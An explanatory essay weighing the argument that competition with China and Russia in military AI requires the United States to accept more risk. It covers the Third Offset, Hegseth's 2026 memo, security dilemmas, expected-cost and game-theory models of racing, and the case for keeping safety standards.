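# Does competition with China in military AI force the United States to accept more risk?

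## What the argument says and where it came from

Military AI is the use of AI by armed forces, for tasks ranging from office work and intelligence analysis to picking targets and steering weapons. The United States, China and Russia are all developing it, and since about 2014 American officials have described that development as a competition the United States could lose. Some of them, along with people who build defence technology, argue that because the rivals are moving quickly and have fewer scruples, the United States has to put AI into service sooner and accept more mistakes.

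Part of this reasoning is now official policy. In a January memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI, alignment means whether a system does what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth did not define "imperfect alignment", but it most naturally means AI that does not fully behave as intended.

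### The premises

Pieced together from speeches and strategy documents, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Military AI will decide future wars.
2. China and Russia are pursuing it.
3. They face fewer moral limits on it than the United States does.
4. Falling behind them would be worse than fielding flawed systems.
5. So the United States must accept more risk.

The first premise is a prediction, and its early advocates presented it as one. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, led the Pentagon's turn to AI. According to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he said his programme "basically hypothesizes" a new era of people and machines fighting together. There is now more evidence. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, credits data software from the American company Palantir with helping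 Ukraine strike Russian positions precisely during the liberation of Kherson. But helping in one campaign doesn't show that such software can decide a war.

Premise 2 is factual and probably the least disputed of the four. China has had a national AI plan since 2017, and the Belfer Center group reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. But "pursuing" is a weak word, because delay is dangerous only if the rivals are close behind or ahead. Hegseth's own memo refers to an American "lead" to build on.

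Premise 3, the claim of unequal constraints, is mostly a factual claim about what Chinese and Russian law, doctrine and commanders allow, though it sounds like a moral judgment. It also predicts what they would do in a war. Robert Work (2015) offered an early version in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*. He hypothesized that authoritarian regimes see their own people as the weak link and so "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". As evidence, he said that Soviet planners had meant to fully automate their "reconnaissance strike complex", a network tying sensors to long-range weapons. That is one precedent, from a state that no longer exists, and it concerns trust in soldiers more than morals. On another occasion, reported in the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, he said that the United States would not give weapons the authority to kill autonomously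 but that other countries might, which is a much weaker claim than premise 3.

The fourth premise is a value judgment that depends on two forecasts, one of the harm from falling behind and one of the harm from flawed systems. Two people could agree on both forecasts and still disagree about the premise if one of them gives more weight to civilian deaths from a faulty American system than to a disadvantage in a war that may never happen. Hegseth's memo contains no estimate of either harm.

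The conclusion is a recommendation, and the premises don't quite support it. For it to follow, tolerating more risk must also produce speed that matters in a fight. If rushed systems fail in combat, or if soldiers learn not to trust them, a military could accept a great deal of risk and still fall behind. The premises also don't establish how much more risk is enough.

The argument does not depend entirely on premise 3. The public text of the January 2026 memo names neither China nor Russia and makes no claim about anyone's morals. Its reasoning is that military AI is a race "and therefore speed wins". Showing that China is as constrained as the United States would therefore not refute the whole argument, but it would remove the reason for thinking that American caution is one-sided. That matters a lot for whether rivals could agree to be cautious together.

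### Three kinds of military AI

"More risk" means different things for different systems. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Work's example was Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. He said the system works out where each incoming rocket will fall and decides itself whether to fire, holding fire if the rocket is going to "land on dirt". He presented this as an exception to his view that only humans should decide on lethal force, because an attack at machine speed calls for a machine that can respond. Iron Dome shoots at rockets, but weapons that would choose human targets raise harder moral questions, because a mistake kills the wrong person.

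Decision support software analyses data and recommends actions, such as which targets to attack, to the people who decide. The standard American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched with Google in 2017. The Belfer Center group says Maven used neural networks to sort through large volumes of battlefield data and to recognise and classify possible targets. Palantir later took the project over, and its successor, the Maven Smart System, is now prominent in NATO's intelligence and surveillance work. A person still makes the decision, but may mistake an early labelling error for an established fact and have little time to check it.

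Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, are the newest of the three. Their possible military uses include planning and cyber operations. The January 2026 memo announced one planning project, Agent Network, to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it, so the project extends to the use of force, although the Pentagon classifies it partly as decision support. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, also point to plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified networks.

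The less dangerous uses in this category include GenAI.mil, a platform where Pentagon staff can use a version of Google's Gemini. The Department of War claims that grounding Gemini's answers in web searches "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented facts. An invented fact that would be a nuisance in a draft memo could be lethal in a strike plan. Work was already arguing in 2015 that an operator working at human speed cannot fight off a determined cyberattack, and that only a learning machine could.

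### The security dilemma and the arms race

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, each keep missiles to deter the other. A buys AI-guided interceptors, purely to protect itself from a surprise attack. B's generals now worry that their missiles would not get through and so no longer deter A. B buys more missiles and automates part of the launch process so that it can fire them faster. A's generals see that B has more missiles and can launch them sooner, conclude that they were right to worry, and automate their own response. Neither government wanted a war or acted unreasonably, but both now have less time to catch a false alarm than before.

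Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make others less safe and lead them to respond. Defence planners often contribute to it by planning for what rivals could do rather than what they intend. Work told his audience in 2015 that he was building a programme around rivals' capabilities, "not necessarily intentions". This is a sensible rule for a defence ministry, since intentions can change faster than arsenals. But when two ministries both follow it, each responds to the worst use the other could make of whatever it buys.

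The dilemma shows a drawback that the five steps leave out, which is how the rival responds. This doesn't refute the argument for accepting more risk. If B really is planning an attack, A would be foolish to hold back.

In everyday speech, an "arms race" means rivals building up weapons as fast as they can because each fears the other. Hegseth uses the phrase in roughly that sense. Scholars reserve it for abnormally fast military growth driven by rivalry, and whether the competition in military AI fits that definition is a separate question.

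### From the Third Offset to "AI-first"

The American side of the story starts in 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel unveiled the "Third Offset Strategy" at the Reagan Defense Forum, an annual conference. Work explained the name there a year later, in the transcript published as the Department of War's *Reagan Defense Forum*. The United States, he said, had never tried to match a great power tank for tank. In the 1950s it offset Soviet numbers with battlefield nuclear weapons, and from the 1970s with precision-guided ones. By 2014 Russia and China were catching up on guided weapons, so the Pentagon went looking for a third advantage and settled on AI and autonomy. Work listed five building blocks:

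- learning machines;
- machines that help people make better decisions;
- wearable electronics and other aids for individual soldiers;
- crewed and uncrewed systems fighting together;
- autonomous weapons.

The programme was tentative. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, told the Pentagon that AI was at an inflection point but that the board could not prove this. Work expected the 2017 budget to include perhaps $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test whether the hypothesis was sound. Work also drew almost the opposite lesson from premise 3 to the one now common. He thought that if authoritarian states automated everything because they distrusted their soldiers, America's advantage lay in trusting its own soldiers and giving them better machines.

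He did introduce the idea of a race, arguing that because commercial firms were driving AI, the technology would be "available to everybody" and no lead would last the way the earlier ones had.

Events in 2017 brought that idea to a wider public. In April the Pentagon set up Project Maven. In July China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated it into English in *Full Translation*. The plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. National defence is one of many aims, alongside manufacturing, medicine, agriculture and care for an ageing population. The plan also acknowledges that China trailed developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips, and it calls for AI to stay "safe, reliable, and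 controllable".

Then, in September, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The line has been quoted often since, and the Belfer Center paper opens with it. The rest of what he said is quoted less often. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, pointed out that Putin went on to call a monopoly on AI undesirable and to promise that Russia would share its know-how if it came out ahead. That promise may be worth nothing, but the remark is still poor evidence that Russia plans to dominate the world with AI.

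American analysts soon linked these events. In his preface to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Paul Scharre cited the Chinese plan, Putin's remark and the Pentagon's own strategy as signs that strategic competition over AI was intensifying. Work, who had left office by then, spoke of a "Sputnik moment". The Week's *US at risk of losing AI arms race to China and Russia* quotes him as saying that the United States could "lead the coming revolution, or fall victim to it".

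The order of events fits what the security dilemma predicts. The Third Offset came before the Chinese plan, which gave as one reason for acting that "the world's major developed countries" were already treating AI as a matter of national security. American officials then cited China's progress as a reason to hurry. This sequence does not prove that the dilemma was at work, since a plan this concerned with industry and public services would very likely have existed without any American military programme.

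The Pentagon's first public AI strategy followed on 12 February 2019 (Department of Defense, *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2019). It summarized a classified document that, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan had approved the previous June. The summary contains both premise 1 and premise 2. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) quoted its warning that without AI the country would be left with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2019) reported its call to move quickly in response to Chinese and Russian progress.

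The conclusion that the United States must accept more risk is harder to find. In a passage quoted in Inside Privacy's *Defense Department Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Pentagon also committed to leading in "the responsible use and development of AI." The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* describes the strategy as a response to both critics who thought the Pentagon was careless about risk and those who thought it was too timid. In 2020, the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, including reliability.

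The balance had shifted by January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates the change to three memos of 9 January and a speech by Hegseth three days later. Hegseth declared an end to America's "peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran a "wartime arms race", according to Asianet Newsable's *US to become AI-first warfighting force to ensure military lead*. The AI strategy memo, whose provisions range from buying models to testing them, orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It describes the same rivalry that Work had described a decade earlier, but Hegseth also claimed premise 4, which Work had not done in his 2015 speeches.

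Participants in the debate now hold one of three positions. Supporters of the argument say the United States must accept more risk from its own systems to stay ahead. Others agree that the competition is real but think that haste weakens security and that the country should compete without lowering its safety standards. A third group says that nothing forces governments to race, and that they have chosen to do so and could choose limits instead.

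## The case for accepting more risk to stay ahead

The case starts from a worry about speed. On 2 May 2016, Robert Work asked an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, to suppose that America's competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines still only help people decide. If the Terminators could decide faster, he asked, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?" Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) calls this a classic security dilemma.

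The question is hard because a bad decision made quickly can beat a good one made slowly. Suppose two gun batteries are firing at each other (the numbers here are invented). One side uses a machine that picks the right target seven times in ten and needs two seconds per shot. The other side uses a team of people and machines that is right 19 times in 20 but needs twenty seconds. In the time the team takes to fire once, the machine fires ten times, with about seven shots at the right target and about three at something else, perhaps a wrecked truck, a school bus or one of its own side's vehicles. A commander who doesn't care about hitting the bus loses less by choosing the faster system than one who does.

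Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, made this connection a few months after Work's speech. Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) reports him saying that American forces take care not to kill civilians and that an adversary who worries less about it can "make decisions more quickly". He described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire and aimed its gun at the target, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. He said that automating the last step would take "nothing" and that others "are not going to be as constrained as we are".

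Kendall also doubted Work's view that people and machines together would outperform machines alone. He said Work might be right, but he didn't know for how long. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, quote a blunter statement he made later as secretary of the Air Force: "if the human is in the loop, you will lose". He meant that people could supervise the system but would lose if they tried to intervene.

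In 2016, though, Kendall described a disadvantage but did not propose removing it. A Pentagon spokesman told Breaking Defense that Kendall had never suggested changing American policies or values. The Army's undersecretary, Patrick Murphy, accepted that competitors have different values but said of American values, "that's not something we're going to compromise". According to *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016), however, Work had hinted in March that American policy could change if enemies with fewer qualms built machines that kill without human input.

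The speed argument is most convincing for defence against a mass attack, as in Work's example of Iron Dome. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that only AI could counter 10,000 AI-enabled drones or hypersonic missiles arriving together. Even Scharre, who rejects the idea of an arms race, accepts that ships and bases already need automated defences against missiles. The disagreement is over how much of war resembles that situation. A headquarters choosing next week's targets does not obviously need to decide within seconds, so speed may not make up for a worse decision there.

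### Three versions of the claim of unequal constraints

When officials say that Russia and China face fewer moral limits, they can mean that these rivals have no ethics, that they have different ethics, or that nobody can hold them to account. Officials often switch between these meanings without noticing.

Lt. Gen. Richard Moore, an Air Force deputy chief of staff, put forward the first two in the same remarks in July 2023. Defense One's *Pentagon AI more ethical than adversaries' because of 'Judeo-Christian society'* (2023) quotes him as saying that American society has a moral compass and "Not everybody does", which suggests that rivals have no ethics at all. He also said that some societies "have a very different foundation than ours", which suggests that they have ethics of a different kind. Religious heritage is a poor explanation in Russia's case because, as Defense One pointed out,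 Russian leaders were justifying the invasion of Ukraine as a defence of Christian society.

Nand Mulchandani, acting director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, came closer to the third version. The Washington Times (2020) paraphrased him as saying in July 2020 that China and Russia were developing surveillance tools and autonomous combat systems without adequate technical or ethical safeguards. But he gave an institutional reason for why the United States did not build surveillance systems like China's, saying, "Our Constitution and privacy laws protect the rights of U.S. citizens." In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Army captains Maggie Smith and Teddy MacDonald likewise argue that China gains data, and so better AI, because its government doesn't have to worry about privacy.

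These versions lead to different predictions. If a rival has no ethics, we should expect it to automate killing wherever that helps it, though it would still have selfish reasons to avoid weapons that hit its own troops. If its ethics are different, the prediction depends on what it values. A ruling party that prizes control might distrust a weapon that acts alone. Hill and Gerras instead expect such regimes to favor these weapons because they distrust their own soldiers, which is roughly the reason Work gave in 2015. The accountability version requires no claim about anyone's values. A Chinese or Russian commander might write careful rules and mean them, but no independent court or legislature could make him keep them in a crisis. This version seems the easiest to defend because outsiders can observe institutions more easily than values.

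Hill and Gerras argue that Russia and China have strong reasons to automate their militaries, because both have shrinking working-age populations and fear their own armies as well as an American lead. The two governments may share some Western worries about letting machines make lethal decisions, but Hill and Gerras expect competition to "probably override these reservations". If so, the same pressure could override American reservations too, and even rivals with the same morals would end up automating.

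The two versions also concern different kinds of speed. A commander who doesn't care about civilians can fire seconds sooner, which was Kendall's worry. A government that answers to nobody can develop and field new systems months or years sooner. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because a country could rush AI into service and still require a person to approve every shot.

Some people who do not argue for taking more risks also say that Russia and China are less concerned about ethics, safety and international law, though whether this is true is a separate question. Scharre, who wants more testing, calls it "undoubtedly true". Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, who also headed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worried that an authoritarian regime "like Russia" could develop weaponised AI. But according to The National Interest's *Is the Pentagon Prepared for Lethal Robotic Weapons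 Systems Unconstrained by Ethics?*, he also thought the United States would "gain tempo and speed and capability" by building in ethical principles from the start.

### Why delay looks dangerous

Hegseth's January 2026 Department of War memo is about how fast new systems reach the troops. Just before his sentence about "imperfect alignment", he wrote that the department must "weaponize learning speed" and treat adoption rates and the time each round of improvement takes as "decisive variables". He didn't derive his judgment about risk from this, but the rest of the memo suggests how the reasoning might go.

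Commercial models change quickly, so a military that takes two years to approve one will field an outdated system. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Some flaws also appear only in use. If operators report them within days and developers correct them, the side that fields a system earlier will learn from its flaws sooner, and Hegseth wanted updates to arrive "faster than the enemy can adapt". Finally, a military can usually repair a faulty system, but it may not get a second chance after losing a major war. Hegseth does not state this last argument, but without something like it his memo would show only that speed is useful, not that it is worth the failures.

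Smith and MacDonald had made much the same case in their Modern War Institute essay, writing that "short-term risk aversion is really long-term risk seeking". In their view, holding back a doubtful system lowers the chance of an accident this year but raises the chance of defeat later if rivals press on. Their model is Tesla, which put its automated driving on public roads early and expected the cars to improve as they collected data, while other companies held back for fear of fatal accidents.

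The comparison with Tesla supports early fielding less than it seems to, because Tesla's cars send back data from ordinary driving every day, while a peacetime military gets little experience of the war it is preparing for. The closest military equivalent is a country already fighting. Ferguson says that Ukraine's drone makers work directly with front-line units and now measure their product cycles in weeks, and that China is short of military training data because it has not fought a war since 1979. This suggests that fielding early without fighting teaches a military only part of what it needs to know. Learning in use also requires people to notice failures, which may be hard with a classified targeting system.

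Smith and MacDonald's advice is to "accept risk now", but they also warn that adopting AI weapons prematurely would be "an equally dangerous threat to our national values". They want the ethical debate to begin before anyone uses the weapons. If the two dangers are equal, it's hard to see how that advice follows, unless the debate can happen quickly.

Supporters argue more persuasively that a flawed AI system should be compared with the flawed human process it would replace. Smith and MacDonald recall the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten Afghan civilians after personnel misread their intelligence. Robert Work has argued that AI could prevent some errors of this kind. Breaking Defense (2019) reports his view that a broadly worded ban on autonomous weapons would also prohibit targeting aids that reduce civilian casualties and friendly fire. If he is right,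 delay means more innocent deaths as well as a loss of military advantage. But this argument supports fielding accurate systems, and a military needs some testing to identify them.

Secrecy makes delay more worrying. Work pointed out that analysts can learn something about a new Russian tank by watching it on parade, but cannot learn much about an enemy's AI until they fight it. If it turned out to be better, he told Breaking Defense (2017), "that's going to be a bad day". This is a reason to keep a safe lead over rivals, but it could also justify almost any amount of haste, since nobody can show that a rival's unseen system is not ahead.

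Supporters don't agree on who is ahead. Smith and MacDonald wrote that the United States was lagging in putting AI to use, while Mulchandani insisted in 2020 that it led in the most important military applications. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) described an American lead that was much narrower in AI than in earlier military technology. Although Mulchandani believed the United States was ahead, he still concluded that "We can't afford to slow down". A country can have reasons to hurry in each of these situations, but they are stronger when its lead is smaller. Three more months of testing would matter little to a country two years ahead, but might matter a lot to one with no lead.

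Tolerating flawed AI also would not fix every weakness that supporters point to. Ferguson, for example, compares a Pentagon plan to reach 300,000 drones by 2027 with Ukraine's expected output of ten million in 2026. The gap is mostly in factories, money and procurement. A faster approval process might help a little, but accepting more software mistakes would not produce more drones.

### What the security commission concluded

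The fullest official statement of the competitive case before 2026 came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Brookings' *A National Strategy for AI Innovation* (2021) says Congress created the commission in 2018 to study AI and national security and develop policies to maintain American leadership. At a Pentagon briefing in April 2021, shortly after the final report appeared, its vice-chair, Robert Work, said that America's technical predominance was under severe threat from China, for the first time since the Second World War, according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In a discussion published by George Washington University (2022), he summed up the message as "a competition that we simply must win".

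The commission wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster, but it did not recommend tolerating more failures. According to Scharre, its report includes a chapter on the risks of autonomous weapons and AI-enabled warfare. The commission found existing methods of test and evaluation inadequate for AI, called for "an entirely new type", and wanted commanders to have "justified confidence" in their systems. It expected Russia and China to field less thoroughly tested systems than the United States, but instead of treating this as a reason to test less, it wanted Washington to warn them that unsafe systems could escalate a conflict by accident.

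Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, combined the same two ideas. He said in 2019 that without "a fully AI-enabled force", the United States would run "an unacceptably high risk of losing" its next major conflict (Defense One, *The Pentagon is 'Absolutely Unapologetic' About Pursuing AI-Powered Weapons*, 2019). But he also stressed rigorous testing before AI reached the field, according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military, algorithmic warfare, and big tech*. Hegseth's memo shares the commission's urgency but adds a judgment that neither the commission nor Shanahan had made.

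Some of the people making this case stand to gain from it. Robert Work was on the board of SparkCognition Government Systems, an AI contractor, by February 2022, according to the company's own interview with him, *5 Questions on AI-Readiness for SGS Board Member Robert Work (Part Two)* (2022). That position can't explain why he first took up the subject, since he was arguing for military AI in 2015 as a government official. Any company that sells AI to the Pentagon benefits when the Pentagon is in a hurry to buy it. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes the head of a technology trade group and a lobbyist, who both cited the race with China in support of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Such financial interests are a reason to want independent evidence for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as how far ahead China is or how ready a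 product is, though they don't make the argument wrong.

### The argument as an inequality

Underneath the speeches is a comparison of expected costs, meaning the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. The United States should accept the extra risk if:

**fall in the chance of defeat × cost of defeat > rise in the chance of a serious failure × cost of that failure**

"Defeat" here means losing a major war to a rival. A "serious failure" is an event such as a strike on a crowd of civilians, or on friendly troops, caused by a flaw that more testing would have found. The chance of defeat is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance of losing it.

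The two cases below cover ten years, and all the numbers are invented. In both, the harm from one serious failure is 1 and the harm from defeat is 100.

| | Fast fielding helps a lot | Fast fielding helps a little |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major war | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of losing it if the US fields slowly | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of losing it if the US fields fast | 40% | 58% |
| Fall in the chance of defeat | 2 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
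| Expected benefit (fall × 100) | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Rise in the chance of a serious failure | 30 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| Expected harm (rise × 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Answer | Accept the risk | Do not accept it |

Both cases assume that defeat is a hundred times worse than a serious failure and that haste makes a failure much more likely. They differ only in how much fielding systems quickly improves the odds of winning a war. Moving fast breaks even if it improves those odds by three percentage points. Nobody can measure the odds of winning a hypothetical war that precisely, so two careful people could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

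The chance of war matters just as much. In his memo for the Department of War, Hegseth told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". Taken literally, that means assuming a 100% chance of war. In the second case, this assumption raises the benefit from 0.2 to 2.0, which is enough to favor accepting the risk, even though China, the technology and the danger of failure are unchanged. Applying this rule in peacetime will therefore lead officials to accept risks that the actual odds of war would not justify.

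Supporters can reply that this leaves out deterrence. Work saw the purpose of the 2015 effort as preventing war by convincing rivals that an attack would fail. Suppose that in the second case fast fielding also cuts the chance of war from 10% to 9%. The chance of defeat then falls from 6% to about 5.2%, a benefit of roughly 0.8 percentage points, and the risk is worth taking. But if fast fielding alarms the rival and raises the chance of war to 11%, the chance of defeat rises to about 6.4%, and the United States would have accepted more failures and become more likely to lose. Even when the new systems work, whether the risk is worth taking can depend on how rivals respond.

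The harms are as uncertain as the probabilities. Some failures would be much worse than a mistaken strike. If an AI system caused an accidental war that did as much harm as defeat, a two-point rise in the chance of such a war would cancel the entire benefit in the first case. Some politicians, meanwhile, describe the harm of falling behind as almost unlimited. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's fear that if America paused AI development for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. is the People's Republic of China). He was speaking of AI in general, but the same reasoning appears in the military debate. If defeat is infinitely bad, even a tiny reduction in its probability justifies any ordinary accident. Arbel and Tokson object that the idea of a race thus replaces the cost-benefit analysis applied to other technologies. Their own warning that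 racing could lead to human extinction raises the same problem, because the inequality gives no answer when both harms are unlimited.

Officials also rarely know in advance how much haste will raise the chance of failure. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre argues that nobody had decided the aircraft was worth the risk of such a crash, because nobody knew how large that risk was.

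Waiting is also risky, so this uncertainty does not defeat the case for accepting more risk. But it makes a single rule for all military AI hard to defend. Hegseth's judgment is very probably right for office software, but it could be badly wrong for an autonomous weapon, whose failures could do thousands of times more damage.

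## The case for competing without lowering safety standards

Many specialists who accept that the rivalry with China is real reject the assumption that the United States must choose between reducing the risk of defeat and reducing the risk of faulty systems. In their view, a system that fails unpredictably makes a military weaker, so lowering safety standards to stay ahead is self-defeating.

Most people who argue for competing without lowering safety standards don't want the Pentagon to slow down. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) complained that it was adopting AI too slowly, partly because of a "false dichotomy" between speed and responsible use. They cited a programme to help headquarters act on large volumes of data. The programme had a basic working version after 18 months and was in use worldwide six months later. Both are former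 Pentagon officials, and Plumb headed the office that led this work, so the example is not independent evidence.

### Why reliability counts as strength

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that "militaries want their systems to work" and that systems with large safety flaws, by definition, do not work well. He was writing mainly about nuclear weapons, but the point applies more widely. He also raises the objection that armed forces everywhere run computer networks with known security holes. He answers that such a network works well until somebody hacks it, while an algorithm can also fail because its training data were poor or because someone used it for the wrong job. This shows that AI has more ways to fail than an ordinary network, but not that militaries will refuse to field it.

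One way that unreliability weakens a force is through the people who are supposed to use the system. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new models undercuts itself, because operators learn not to trust a model if nobody has mapped how it fails, and then they work around it. (Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.)

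Enemies can also exploit flaws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that corrupted training data, misleading inputs and electronic attack can turn reliance on autonomy into "a targetable vulnerability". A fault that appears once in a thousand ordinary cases may appear every time after an enemy learns to trigger it. Laboratory results can also hide weaknesses. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) reports that the best object-detection models that can run on small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

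Trusting military AI too much is as dangerous as trusting it too little. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first expect more of a technology than it can deliver and stop looking for its errors. Later, when it has improved, they may trust it less than it deserves. The aim is calibration, his term for expectations that match performance, and soldiers probably can't achieve it without good test results.

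But an unreliable system can still be useful. In Army evaluations in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A commander with far more images than analysts can review might reasonably want Maven anyway, especially if people check its results before anyone fires. Reliability matters most when errors do serious harm and are hard to spot. In other cases, a small gain in reliability may not always justify a small delay.

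### The contest in speed

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes two ways competition could leave every country less safe. One is that countries could compete to act faster on the battlefield. Scharre thinks people and machines together currently make the best decisions, but that machines alone make faster ones.

This is the security dilemma applied to speed, as in Robert Work's question about Terminators. If country A lets its air defences fire without human approval, country B automates its response to keep up, and A can regain its advantage only by automating more, perhaps including the decision to strike B's launchers. Each step makes sense given the one before it, but at the end neither side is ahead and people on both sides control less of the fighting. Scharre compares this to predators and prey that evolve to run faster without either gaining on the other. A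 war fought this way could spread further than anyone intended, and political leaders might struggle to stop it because their own forces would be acting faster than they could decide.

Competition for speed has already contributed to accidents in financial markets. A trading firm that is a few milliseconds faster than its competitors can make a lot of money, so firms handed their trades to algorithms. No firm wanted a crash, but automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices swing sharply within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading for a set time when a price moves too quickly. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no circuit breakers, and warned of a "flash war".

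The comparison with trading algorithms is better for explaining how a flash war could start than for judging how likely one is. Trading algorithms interact all day, whereas the automated weapons of two rivals seldom meet in peacetime. This gives a flash war fewer chances to begin, but it also means that neither side can learn beforehand how its systems will react to the other's. Pauses would also be harder to arrange, because a regulator can impose one on every trader at once, while two armies would have to agree on one and trust each other to keep it.

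Scharre presents all this as a possibility, and he accepts that commanders want control over their own forces. Horowitz gives that motive more weight. He thinks leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis, and that nuclear states are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI if they doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. If he is right, a country's incentive to automate depends partly on how secure it already feels.

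### The contest in fielding dates

The other mechanism affects the months before a system enters service. Suppose A and B are both developing targeting software. Being first is worth 2 to the leader and costs the other side 2. Skipping the tests gets the software out sooner but costs 1 in accidents. (The numbers are invented.)

| | B tests fully | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: +1 |
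| **A skips tests** | A: +1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

A does better by skipping tests whether B tests (+1 instead of 0) or skips (−1 instead of −2). The same is true for B, so both skip. They field their software at the same time, so neither gains a lead, but both still have the accidents. Both would have been better off testing. Scharre calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety.

Now suppose the untested software works so badly that being first with it is worth only 0.8. If B tests, A gets −0.2 by skipping and 0 by testing. If B skips, A gets −1 by skipping and −0.8 by testing. Whatever B does, A does better by testing, so there is no race to the bottom.

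This is awkward for people who hold both that unreliable systems are poor weapons and that governments will rush to field them, because it is unclear why anyone would race to get a poor weapon. The most likely explanation is that governments don't know how poor it is. Early in Horowitz's cycle, they may believe that being first is worth 2 when it is worth 0.8, and they would find out only by testing. Scharre adds that pressure can distort how organisations see a risk, which sociologists have offered as one cause of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster.

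Armed forces are also used to accidents. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the services. A slow bureaucracy does not protect against accidents, because it can still rush steps that need more time. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, which Frank Kendall later called "acquisition malpractice".

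Scharre has less evidence that foreign competition causes such shortcuts. In his main example, the V-22 programme, the manager blamed a funding deadline, not a rival. Competition with China could plausibly add to the pressure to take shortcuts, but Congress and the budget calendar can evidently create that pressure even without foreign competition.

### Superiority and security

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, doubts that technology makes a country as safe as expected, even when it works. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he accepts the reasons for seeking technological superiority but denies that superiority is the same as security. The usual justification is that superior weapons deter attack, but deterrence, he writes, "is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". Fear of American weapons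 can persuade a rival not to attack, but it can't keep the rival from having an accident, because accidents aren't deliberate.

Danzig next argues that rivals usually acquire a new technology soon after its inventor does. He expects many of them to have lower safety standards and less money for safety. American advances therefore end up putting dangerous systems in the hands of less careful rivals, and those systems interact with American ones in ways that nobody planned. Such interactions could cause accidents, and *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, names an accident at sea as one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China.

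This makes the claim of unequal constraints an argument for caution. If China and Russia really are less careful, Washington has more reason to fear their accidents, and pushing them to move faster would be unwise. Supporters of faster fielding can answer that China will build these systems whatever the United States does. Danzig doesn't recommend holding back, and he says nobody can reliably estimate the risks he describes. His argument shows that superiority carries risks its advocates tend to leave out, but not that those risks outweigh the benefits.

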